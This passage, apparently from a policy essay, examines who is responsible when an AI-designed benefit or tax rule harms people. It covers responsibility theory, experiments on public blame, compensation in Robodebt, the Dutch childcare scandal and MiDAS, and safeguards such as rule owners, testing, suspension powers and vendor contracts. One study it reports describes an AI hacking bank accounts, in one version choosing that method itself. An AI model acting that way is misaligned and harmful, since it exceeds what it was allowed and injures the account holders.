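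Avoiding diffusion of responsibility is also difficult. Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that a procedure that never makes two parties responsible at once must be an elected dictatorship. With only two parties, one must be a dictator from the start. The proof covers parties who act in turn and know what the others have done, so it excludes secret ballots. A majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only because no individual voter is responsible for the result.

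The converse of the theorem is false, because responsibility can still be diffused in an elected dictatorship. If the US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, the bill dies even though either could have made it law. Both are responsible, although Congress, treated as one party, had the power to decide the matter either way from the start.

To remove diffusion of responsibility from the benefit case, a government would have to stop the developer, the official and the electorate from each holding a veto. That would make it easier to name a culprit but would remove safeguards. Mohsen and Naumov treat having several responsible parties as a goal. They define "peer k-oversight" as an arrangement in which at least k parties are responsible for every harmful outcome, so that each provides a check on the others. They prove that if any division of the decisions achieves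 this, some division among only k parties does too.

This approach suits public rules better than searching for a single decision-maker does. In the benefit case, voters could still have stopped the formula after the developer and the official had both failed to. But the proof considers only the power to act, so a party that knows nothing about the defect still counts as a safeguard. Three vetoes offer little protection if all three parties rely on the same faulty test.

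*Voids or Fragmentation*, by the philosophers Braham and van Hees, proves a related trade-off between "voids", which are outcomes for which no one is responsible, and "fragmentation", where different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. In a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation. Responsibility for the harm done by a benefit rule could fragment in this way if the developer was responsible for the zero payment, the official for the lack of an exemption, and the voters for abolishing an older grant that ill people could have used instead. Each choice might look harmless alone, so an inquiry has to ask whether anyone had the job of looking at all three together.

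Such combinations can also arise when a group votes separately on linked questions, as with the voters who wanted higher benefits, lower taxes and no borrowing. Duijf and Van De Putte describe a dispute over whether these votes leave nobody responsible. Braham and van Hees argue that they do not, if members may vote against their sincere opinions. A member who foresees a bad combined result could then vote tactically to prevent it. Expecting this may be fair in a committee of three, but it is much less realistic with 100,000 voters who cannot predict one another's choices.

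### Duty, competence and benefit

The measures can help an inquiry list the parties whose choices mattered, but they cannot show which of them behaved badly. Suppose only one printer could have produced the ballot papers in time. There would have been no referendum without the printer, so the printer scores 1 and could have guaranteed that the formula failed. If the printer saw a 20% chance of a defect, its degree of blame is 0.2, the same as the official's. Yet the official's job was to check the formula, while the printer's was to print what the government sent, and neither measure takes such duties into account.

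They also leave out intentions and the other choices available. Chockler and Halpern say that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally also requires looking at his alternatives. In the benefit case, we would judge the official's approval very differently if the only other option had been a rule that harmed more people.

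Competence matters too. A specialist with a month to test the formula and a new recruit with an hour to read it both get a responsibility score of 1 for approving it. The degree of blame can distinguish them, but only if the investigator expects less of the recruit.

Parties can also contribute unequally. Chockler and Halpern imagine one person dumping 900 pounds of garbage and another dumping 100 pounds on a porch that collapses because it can bear only 999 pounds. Both get the same score, although many would hold the first more responsible. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving contributions different weights. That is easy with pounds of garbage, but there is no obvious way to weigh a developer's months of design work against an official's signature.

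Finally, the scores don't depend on who gained. A yes voter who receives an extra $10 a month under the formula scores 1/10,000, the same as a yes voter who later falls ill and loses everything. The developer's score would be the same whether it had worked for nothing or earned $5 million. How much each party must legally pay is a separate question, and the amount may have little to do with its score.

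## Where the public puts the blame

Most people who hear about a harmful rule will simply blame someone rather than work out how responsible each party is. Whom they blame can affect who loses office or how much compensation a jury awards. A minister who expects blame may hope that people will blame a machine or a referendum instead. Researchers have tested parts of this idea in surveys and in games played for small sums of money. Their results conflict, partly because "using a machine" can mean buying a system, taking its advice or letting it decide.

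### Public bodies that use AI

Two large survey experiments on public bodies produced different results. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information on citizens’ blame*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) described administrative errors to 1,098 Chinese citizens. Participants blamed the authorities less when an AI system had made the decision, or helped to make it, than when an official had made it alone. They assigned more blame when told how deserving the victims were.

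Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about public services that discriminated. Participants did not hold a public body to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. But they held it more responsible if it had developed the algorithm in-house than if an outsider had.

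The type of harm may explain part of the disagreement, since an error can look like a glitch while discrimination suggests that somebody did wrong. It can't explain all of it, because earlier research on discrimination also found less outrage at algorithms than at people. The country may matter too. Dutch participants had lived through the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office used a discriminatory model, and they may have learned not to accept the computer as an excuse, though nobody has tested this.

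The Dutch finding about in-house systems suggests a problem for government accountability. A department could attract less blame by buying a benefit formula than by designing the same one itself, even though it would have approved the formula either way.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that making an AI system explainable had little effect on how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. Concerns about unfairness and harm increased blame on developers and users, but had little or no effect on blame for the AI.

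### Officials who follow the machine's advice

Critics of algorithms in government often worry that an official can use one to avoid blame. If people get hurt after she follows its advice, she can point to the score it gave, but if she rejected the advice, the score is evidence against her. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested both fears on American adults in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*.

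Participants read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge decided alone or after an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. In two samples of 923 and 1,842 people, participants placed about 9% more blame on a judge who had followed the algorithm's recommendation than on one who had decided alone, and about 6% more on a judge who had gone against it. They also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce the blame on the judge.

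The increases were small, and neither was statistically significant in a third sample of 1,423 people. It is clearer that the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm. There was also some evidence that people thought a judge who agreed with the algorithm had given up her duty to use her own judgement.

When a judge ignored the advice, people with the most trust in experts blamed her about 33% more than those with the least.

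*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports an experiment with real money in which participants could give up some of their own to punish people who had behaved selfishly. Some of those people had first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by an AI system or a person. Participants punished selfishness less after selfish advice than after no advice, and more after generous advice. They held selfish people more responsible when the advice they followed came from an AI rather than a person, but did not punish them more.

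Both experiments suggest that people treat advice from a machine much like advice from a human. They differ on whether bad advice excuses the person who follows it, probably because Leib and colleagues studied ordinary people tempted by money, whereas a judge's job is to weigh advice. An official who approves a benefit formula is more like the judge.

Officials may still believe that an algorithm will protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. The researcher suggests that judges expected some of the blame to fall on the recommendation if their decision turned out to be wrong. An inquiry should therefore ask officials what they thought would happen if they rejected the machine's proposal, even if they were mistaken.

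### Handing the choice to someone else

Delegation offered much better protection in a game from Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012). Students in Zurich played in groups of four for points worth 3 Swiss francs each. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and the second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could also let the second player choose. One of the other two could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

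In the main version, with 144 students, the first player could delegate only to the second player. In another version, with 132 students, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40% chance of picking the unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose it (main version) | 4.27 | 0.75 |
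| First player delegated and second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player chose it (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| First player delegated to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person reduced the first player's punishment by about 70%, while delegating to the die reduced it by about 36%. Players seemed to expect this, since 17% delegated when nobody could punish them and 56% did when somebody could. Delegating still reduced the first player's punishment when another 96 students played ten rounds, so the victims didn't learn from experience to punish the person who had delegated.

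As with the die, nobody can take money from an AI system. But the system doesn't choose at random, and it usually has a company behind it. A minister who buys a formula from a vendor is therefore more like a player who delegates to a person, which may be why the Dutch participants judged public bodies less harshly when they had not developed their own systems.

People may even blame someone who had no good option. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) describes a game in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Players who delegated to this person still received less punishment than those who made an unfair choice directly, and the intermediary received more. An official whose minister lets her choose only between two harsh formulas could end up in Elish's "moral crumple zone" in the same way. The intermediary in the game did not receive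 this extra punishment when they could only start a random draw between the two outcomes.

Using someone else only to deliver the news can backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced how the money would be split. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair split. Garofalo and Rott attribute the extra punishment to how the spokespersons delivered the news. A minister who sends the vendor to explain a harmful formula on television may therefore be blamed more because of how the vendor explains it.

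Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring responsibility in such chains of decisions by how much each step makes the bad outcome look more likely. A party's share is the increase from its own step divided by the total of all the increases.

Suppose people see a 30% chance that a harsh benefit formula will become law. The minister raises the chance to 60% by putting the formula to a referendum, and the voters raise it to 100% by passing it. The minister's share of the responsibility is 30/(30 + 40), or 43%, and the voters' share is 57%. If the formula were so popular that calling the referendum raised the chance to 95%, the minister's share would be 65/(65 + 5), or 93%. A minister who calls a vote she is almost sure to win therefore keeps nearly all the responsibility.

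This measure explained the punishments in the game better than either the unfairness of the outcome or the players' intentions did. But it assigns full responsibility to a player who delegated to the die, and the students were more forgiving of such players.

### Who cast the deciding vote

In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014) had a small group vote instead of having one person decide. They put 144 students into groups of three voters and three receivers. The voters decided by majority whether everyone got 5 points or each voter got 9 and each receiver got 1. They voted one after another, and everyone could see how each person had voted. One receiver could then take away up to 7 points from the voters.

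| Voter's part in an unequal result | Average points taken |
|---|---|
| Cast the deciding vote for it | 2.12 |
| Voted for it earlier, while the result was still open | 1.72 |
| Voted for it after the result was settled | 0.86 |
| Voted against it | 0.15 |

The number of points receivers took from a voter varied with the order of voting, although degree of responsibility does not. After a 3–0 vote, each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but receivers took 1.5 points from the first voter, 1.85 from the second and 0.86 from the third. Some voters seemed to anticipate this. About a fifth of those who chose the unequal split when their vote was decisive avoided casting the deciding vote when they could leave it to a later voter.

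Later studies disagree about the extra punishment for the deciding voter. Kraus (2023), in *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, could not reproduce it and found that punishment depended on how unkind a vote was. Kraus had changed the game by preselecting one of the two splits and using two different legitimate procedures to give groups the right to decide, which may explain the different result. In the original study, the deciding voter received only 0.4 more punishment points than an earlier voter, out of a possible seven, so the difference could easily disappear in another sample.

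Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Blame and praise*, did find extra punishment for the deciding voter, using groups of five voters and five recipients. But only about 30 recipients took part in each version of the experiment, and they fell into three types: some hardly punished anyone, some focused on the deciding voter, and others punished people according to how they had voted. A sample with fewer recipients who focused on the deciding voter might show no effect, which could help explain why the studies disagree. The first person to vote for the unfair split received no extra punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure was related to the punishments here too, but predicted them no better than simpler measures did.

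The findings about the deciding vote apply more directly to a parliament than to a referendum. Members of parliament often vote in public, so newspapers can single out the member whose late change of mind passed a harmful law, even if every other yes vote was just as necessary. In a referendum held by secret ballot, nobody knows who cast the deciding vote, or whether there was one.

An earlier experiment cited by Bhatia and colleagues is closer to a referendum, because all its participants voted at the same time. In that experiment, the power to make the proposal was an important factor in whom people held responsible. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a minister who writes the ballot question will find it hard to pass all the blame to the voters.

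### When people blame the AI itself

People blame an AI system more when it seems to have made a choice. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI that hacked bank accounts after a user told it to make money. In one of their five studies, about 160 participants rated blame from 0 to 100. They gave the user 87 and the AI 47 when the user had ordered the hacking, but gave the user 50 and the AI 74 when the AI had chosen the method itself.

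Most machine-designed rules resemble the second case, since officials set an aim and the system works out the rates or weights. The public may therefore blame the system more than the officials. However, a tax schedule that a legislature has debated will probably seem less like the machine's own choice than a bank robbery does.

In another of the studies, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the scenario. Ratings of the user fell, but ratings of the AI barely changed. Participants also judged a developer who had ignored alarming test results about as harshly as one who had never run the tests. The two scenarios differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the public would not excuse a developer's ignorance of a problem if the developer had never tested for it.

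A court or an inquiry can't hold an AI system at fault, so any blame people give it must go elsewhere or disappear. In an experiment reported in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tracked this blame by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each. The jurors could first divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then had to divide it again without the AI.

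In the first round, 36% of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one case. Three of them initially each assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but then reassigned the AI's share in different ways.

| Juror | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Scaled up everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
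| Moved fault from the company to the others | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the victim lost $100,000 and the law reduced her compensation by her share of the fault, the first juror would award her $90,000 and the third $75,000, even though her conduct was the same in both rounds.

How often blame shifted in this way depends on the standard of comparison. If the standard is that the company should absorb the AI's entire share, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI. If the standard allows everyone else's share to grow in proportion, the figure is 27%. The higher figure is the right one for anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee.

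All four cases concerned private injuries rather than public rules: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. The victims had also contributed to the harm, for example by ignoring advice to back up the files. Most people who lose money under a bad benefit formula have done nothing comparable, so less blame might shift to them. But officials can make victims look careless, as Michigan's agency did when it treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

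In a final round, many jurors learned about a legal rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change who paid. Only about 4% of their judgments then crossed the rule's threshold, compared with about 2% among jurors who had not learned of such a rule. One juror who crossed it lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's right to compensation, while giving the same reasons as before. To avoid such adjustments, an inquiry could write down its findings about fault before it discusses who should pay.

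### An AI-designed rule that voters approved

None of these experiments combined an AI-designed policy with a popular vote. DeepMind's researchers put a machine-designed scheme to a vote, but they measured which scheme players preferred, not whom they would blame if it hurt them. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions affected British people's trust in government and sense of control. Descriptions that stressed efficiency increased trust but reduced people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that AI systems were hard to understand, replace or challenge.

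Researchers could test directly where the public puts the blame by describing the same harmful benefit formula to four groups of people, varying whether officials or an AI system designed it and whether a minister or the voters approved it. Without such a test, the existing findings support different answers. The delegation games suggest that a minister could escape much of the blame by giving voters the choice, but the players in those games delegated to one person whom others could punish, whereas nobody can dismiss an electorate.

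The injured people in the games had also played no part in the decision. After a referendum, many of the people harmed by a rule will have voted for it. They may prefer to blame the minister or the developer, since blaming the voters would mean blaming themselves.

### How an inquiry can use these findings

An inquiry can't determine who is responsible from public blame. In these experiments, blame depended on the order in which people voted, and it fell on an intermediary who had no fair option. But the members of an inquiry probably share these habits, so they can use the experiments to see where their own judgement may go wrong.

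| Where blame may drift | What the inquiry should check |
|---|---|
| Away from an agency that bought its system | Who at the agency chose the vendor, approved the objective and accepted the tests |
| From a minister to the official who made the last choice | Whether the official could have refused every option |
| Onto the member who cast the deciding vote | Who wrote the proposal, and who else voted for it knowing the risk |
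| From the AI to the victims | Whether the victims did anything that would count against them if no AI had been involved |

The last of these errors can begin with the wording of a report. If a draft blames "the algorithm" for cutting off sick people's benefits, its writers should instead name the people who set the objective, skipped the test or signed the formula. Otherwise they may leave some of the blame unassigned and later put it on whoever is convenient.

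Complaints that blame the machine can still be useful evidence. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, recommend sorting them by what they reveal. Some people don't understand how a system reached its answer, which points to a missing explanation. A complaint such as "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that the system took control away from people who should have had it. Others object that the result was unacceptable, which raises questions about the standards behind the design. The argument draws on earlier research, and no one has tried the method in a public inquiry, but it gives investigators a sensible way to read thousands of letters.

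The members can also test their conclusions by imagining that a human consultant wrote the same formula, with the same data and the same warnings. If they would then blame the official more for signing it, or the sick claimants less for losing their benefits, they need to explain why the machine makes a difference.

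## Settling in advance who will explain, who can be removed and who will pay

Governments usually begin paying for the harm a rule has done before an inquiry has worked out who was at fault. In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, most of the money came from taxpayers, including people who had opposed the schemes. A government that adopts a machine-designed rule can decide beforehand how to share the cost of any harm. It can also name the person who will have to explain the rule and could lose their job over it.

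### Who paid for earlier failures

Under Robodebt, the Australian government wrongly claimed A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government refunded what it had collected and paid A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, with A$475 million for compensation, A$60 million for running the payment scheme and A$13.5 million for legal costs.

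The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a total of more than A$2.4 billion, which seems to add the face value of the cancelled debts to the two settlements. The government either never collected those debts or had no right to keep the money, so the settlements alone, up to A$660.5 million, are a better measure of what the scheme cost taxpayers.

About 125,000 people have registered for the new compensation. If all of them were eligible, they would receive an average of about A$3,500 after the company that financed the lawsuit takes A$35 million. A person who repaid a debt based wholly on averaging can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who ask for an individual assessment may get more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The court expects the last payments by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after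 the scheme ended.

The victims' lawyers alleged misconduct by five senior officials, but the government is paying the whole settlement. Justice Beach explained that an employer can be liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, and these officials were running a government programme for the government's benefit. He thought holding the government liable for them would have been "smooth sailing", although proving what each official knew would have been difficult.

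The Dutch government has spent far more on the childcare benefits scandal. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of a minister's answers to parliament, puts the cost at about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, all from the general budget. The minister expected to need no more than €11.6 billion in total. Every recognised victim gets at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400, but these payments account for only about €1.7 billion. Palmen (2026), the minister in charge, writes in a progress report that the recovery scheme also deals with debts, further damages and support for children and former partners.

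Compensation in the Netherlands has been slow because the scheme was designed after the harm. Judges there have ordered the recovery agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a deadline, and it has missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

Michigan's legislature set aside $20 million for people whom MiDAS had falsely accused of fraud (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024). About 3,000 people shared the money and got back more than the agency had taken from them (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The agency had first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, but the state's Supreme Court limited who could claim. The settlement cost less than half as much as MiDAS, which cost $52 million (Bridge Michigan, 2024). The contractors settled a separate federal lawsuit, so they may have paid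 some people too.

Spread evenly over the population, these sums come to about $2 for each Michigan resident, A$24 for each Australian and up to €640 for each person in the Netherlands. Taxes don't depend on how people voted, so voters pay whether or not they are to blame.

### Three ways to divide the bill

Suppose a machine-designed benefit formula wrongly costs 10,000 people A$10,000 each, or A$100 million in all. An inquiry finds the state 60% at fault and the vendor 40%, but the vendor is insolvent and can pay only A$10 million of its A$40 million share. Whether the state or the victims bear the remaining A$30 million depends on which rule of payment applies.

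| Rule of payment | Victims receive | Vendor pays | State pays in the end | Who is left short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State pays first, then recovers what it can from the vendor | A$100 million | A$10 million | A$90 million | Taxpayers, by A$30 million |
| Joint and several liability | A$100 million | A$10 million | A$90 million | Taxpayers, by A$30 million |
| Each pays its share of fault | A$70 million | A$10 million | A$60 million | Victims, by A$30 million |

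The first two rules give the same totals but treat victims differently. Under joint and several liability, victims may recover the whole loss from any party at fault, but they have to sue and win first. They also need a party that has money and can legally be sued. If the state were immune, they could recover only the vendor's A$10 million, or A$1,000 each.

The state should bear the risk that a vendor becomes insolvent, because it chose the vendor and could have checked the vendor's accounts. The alternative is to make each party pay only for its own share of the fault, on the principle that nobody should pay for somebody else's mistake. Australian law does this for many negligence claims over purely financial losses. The rule is reasonable between companies that chose to do business with each other, but people who depend on a benefit didn't choose the vendor.

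Blaming voters could make this rule even worse for victims. If the inquiry found the state 40% at fault, the vendor 40% and the voters 20%, victims would get A$40 million from the state and A$10 million from the vendor. They could not recover the voters' share, because nobody can sue an electorate. A government that wants to assign part of the fault to voters should therefore pay that part from taxes.

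Having the state pay first is the best of the three for victims, but it gives officials little reason to pursue the vendor afterwards, especially if a lawsuit would reveal their own emails. An auditor or the justice ministry could decide whether to sue instead. The state could also require the vendor to carry A$40 million of insurance from the start. If the insurer paid, the state would bear only its own A$60 million share.

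### An owner, a record and tests

The first thing to settle is who owns the rule. In the Dutch scandal, two ministers could each blame the other's ministry. A named owner has to explain the rule in public and can be removed for failing to look after it.

Australian law often names someone already. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) advises that a law should treat a computer's decision as made by a nominated person, usually the minister, the head of the department or agency, or the agency itself if it is a separate legal entity. But an agency can't resign, and a minister responsible for 200 rules won't know much about any of them. A junior manager might know the rule well but be unable to refuse it. The best person to answer for a rule is probably the least senior one who has the power to reject it and the staff to check it. The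 role takes time and may require higher pay because it is riskier. People also change jobs, so whoever answers for a rule should give their successor a signed list of its known problems.

The owner should keep a record of what the machine proposed and what people changed, because otherwise officials and the developer can blame each other for the same number. Suppose an AI system proposed full benefits for anyone who works at least 12 hours a week, and an official raised the threshold to 16 to save money. If people who work 14 hours then can't pay their rent, a one-page table of changes would show that the official chose the 16-hour threshold. The record should also include the objective, the model's version and the main options that officials rejected.

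Storing these records is cheap, but writing down reasons takes time, and officials who fear publicity may settle awkward points by phone instead of in writing. An agency can also make the record useless by keeping 10,000 pages of chatbot logs but no list of changes.

Next, someone independent of the developer should test the rule on the groups it could hurt most. A large random sample can miss them. If 500 people in a population of a million have a rare condition, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of including none of them, so the testers have to look for such people deliberately. This testing could have exposed the mishandling of diabetes in Arkansas before anyone lost care.

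Such tests cost money and may require sensitive health data. They become a formality if the developer chooses the groups, or if the minister has announced a launch date that nobody dares to move. The owner can reduce that risk by writing down beforehand which results would stop the rule, such as any person with no other income losing more than 5% of a benefit.

### What to tell voters

If the rule goes to a vote, the government needs to publish a plain statement of who would gain, who would lose and what the tests could not establish. An independent body should write it, since the minister wants to win the vote. The statement is meant to prevent voters from approving a formula without learning what it will do to them or their neighbours. Publishing it may cause the minister to lose the vote, and campaigners will dispute the forecasts.

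A statement that incomes "may change by between −40% and +30%" can be accurate and still tell people very little. The body could test a draft by giving it to 100 ordinary people with a description of one family, then asking them whether that family would gain or lose. If 45 of them got it wrong, the draft would need rewriting.

### Stopping or correcting the rule

A trial limits the number of people a bad rule can hurt. An agency could try a benefit formula in one region and pay each person there the old amount or the new one, whichever is higher. If 1,000 people would have lost an average of A$500 a month, six months of this protection would cost A$3 million. Some people outside the region will complain that they missed the higher payments, and people inside it may behave differently because they know the trial will end.

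An expiry date forces a legislature to look at the rule again. The Dutch parliament knew in 2010 that parents were repaying money because of other people's fraud, but no deadline made it act. Legislators can still turn an expiry date into a formality, though, by renewing 50 rules in one vote. The law also has to state what happens if they don't renew the rule, because people will still need their benefits. Returning to the old system may be hard. Arkansas, for example, could not easily go back to letting nurses decide hours of care after adopting a formula.

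Between those dates, one officer should be able to suspend the rule alone, so that somebody is always responsible for letting harm continue. A mistaken suspension can be expensive. If a formula takes A$6,000 a year from each of 10,000 people, suspending it costs the state A$5 million a month, while leaving it in force costs those people the same amount. The state can borrow that money much more easily than they can, which is a good reason to suspend first when the evidence is unclear. The power becomes a formality if the officer reports to the rule's owner or receives no complaints data.

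The law should also set conditions for ending a suspension. Australia's employment department began suspending some severe automated welfare penalties more than two years ago because of IT errors and failures to follow social security policy. According to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026), it planned to resume them in late October 2026. The department promised IT changes and better training, but advocates said it had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions. An independent test before the restart would have given both sides better evidence about whether the problems were fixed.

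An appeal helps only if the person who hears it can change the result. Since November 2025 Australia has used a computer tool to classify older people for home-care funding, and for most of a year the assessors who met them could not override it. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), a policy paper by the independent Australian MP Kate Chaney, describes a review process that could take up to 90 days. The reviewer could reassess the person and re-enter the information, but the tool still set the result. By July 2026 the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, iTnews reports.

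People also need a way to challenge the rule itself. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging while Robodebt was running, as the Federal Court of Australia notes, but the government kept using it on everyone else. An agency could avoid this by requiring the rule's owner to review it after, say, ten successful appeals on the same ground, and by sending those results to the officer who can suspend it.

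An agency needs enough staff to decide the appeals it receives. If it sends 20,000 notices a week, 5% of people appeal and each appeal takes two hours, it needs 50 people working 40 hours a week. If it hires only ten, people still have a formal right of appeal, but the backlog grows by 800 cases a week.

### The vendor's contract

The contract has to support all of these arrangements, so the agency should settle its terms before choosing the vendor. The contract should require the vendor to disclose its test results, report later changes to the model, let outside experts run the system and make staff available to an inquiry. In Arkansas, people learned of the diabetes error only through a lawsuit. An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, should make the vendor pay for faults it introduced or hid, but not for a policy that ministers chose.

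Vendors will charge more for such promises, and small firms may not bid. An indemnity can also be worth very little. In the A$100 million example, a promise to cover A$40 million is worth A$10 million if the vendor has no insurance. A clause limiting liability to the price of a A$5 million contract would reduce its value to A$5 million. The agency should calculate how much the vendor could pay after a plausible disaster, then require insurance for the difference.

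### Australia's bill and the government's framework

Australia has debated these safeguards more than most countries because of Robodebt. On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney introduced a bill to create one set of legal duties for automated decisions across the federal government. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says the bill would require agencies to be open about where they use automation, require human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and give people a right to fast review. It would also create a public register under the Commonwealth Ombudsman, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). The bill is meant to carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, for a legal framework and a body to monitor automated decisions. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Chaney told parliament the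 government had accepted both but had not implemented them.

The bill has little chance without government support. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists no stage after its introduction and second reading on that day. The government is unlikely to back the bill because it is preparing its own framework, which a spokesperson said should be "appropriate, effective, and durable". That work has been slow. The government held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, which drew 41 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of the framework, and her department was still consulting in September.

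The government's policy on its own use of AI, last updated in December 2025, already requires agencies to name accountable officials and assess the impact of AI tools. But as Chaney points out, the policy isn't law, and it wouldn't have covered Robodebt because it doesn't apply to automation without AI. From 10 December 2026, privacy law may also require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects, even if a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. The Information Commissioner's office had found that only four of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so.

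Chaney's bill would provide the human override, the register and the appeal. Chaney's paper also calls for publishing a system's weights and test results, which would help expose a bad formula early. But the proposals concern decisions about individuals, so they would do much less about an AI system that designed a tax schedule for parliament to enact. They also don't settle whether the state or the vendor ultimately pays.

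### American and Canadian rules

In the United States, the main guidance on federal agencies' use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer those affected a human review or appeal where appropriate. They had a year to comply or stop using the system.

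This guidance covers several of the steps above, including a way to switch a system off. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements in writing, and people harmed by a rule generally can't sue to enforce a White House memorandum. It is also unclear whether the guidance applies to a regulation that a language model drafted. The Transportation Department could argue that the principal basis for its decision was the judgement of the employee who reviewed the draft, though that argument would be weak if the employee had only proofread it.

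Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments have had to follow since 2020, requires stronger safeguards for riskier systems. Before using a system, a department fills in a long questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the results. The answers place the system at one of four levels. A computer may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

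The scoring can reduce a careful procedure to a formality. Level III begins just above 50% of the possible risk points, and a department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. A system that scores 58% would be at level III, but the reduction brings its score to 49.3% (0.85 × 58%), so it drops to level II and no longer needs a person to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards makes sense, but a department fills in the questionnaire about its own system and has an obvious reason to be generous.

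Canada's approach is still the most practical of these models because it requires less work for a parking permit than for a disability benefit. But like Chaney's bill, it focuses on decisions about particular people or businesses, so a government that wants to cover the design of a tax or benefit formula would have to extend the assessment to the AI system that proposed it.

### Delay and defensive administration

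The most obvious objection to all this is that it would delay good rules. Suppose a new formula would give 10,000 families an extra A$2,000 a year. Six months of testing would cost them A$10 million. But the formula might have a hidden defect that would cause the A$100 million loss in the earlier example. If testing would certainly find such a defect, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of one is above 10%. If testing would find only half of such defects, the chance has to be above 20%. A bad rule can also make people lose their homes or harm their health, so a government should accept some delay even when the chance is lower.

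Chaney concedes that rights of review could produce a flood of requests, and that publishing a system's workings could help people game it or reveal a company's secrets. The paper would allow limited exceptions and drop review rights for some low-risk decisions. It also argues that safeguards could speed up automation in the long run, because governments struggle to introduce systems that people don't trust. Its survey of 761 people in Chaney's electorate found that more than 80% were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to help make decisions, though people who answer a politician's survey may not be typical.

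Defensive administration is harder to prevent. An official who could lose their job over a new formula, but never over the old one, has a reason to keep the old one even if it hurts more people. Officials might also call an AI system a "drafting aid" to avoid an assessment, or commission reports mainly to protect themselves. Governments can reduce the first problem by making someone responsible for the old formula too, and by publishing who loses under it. They can also promise not to punish an official who ran the tests, recorded the doubts honestly and made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. That protection should end if the official learns of the harm and does nothing.
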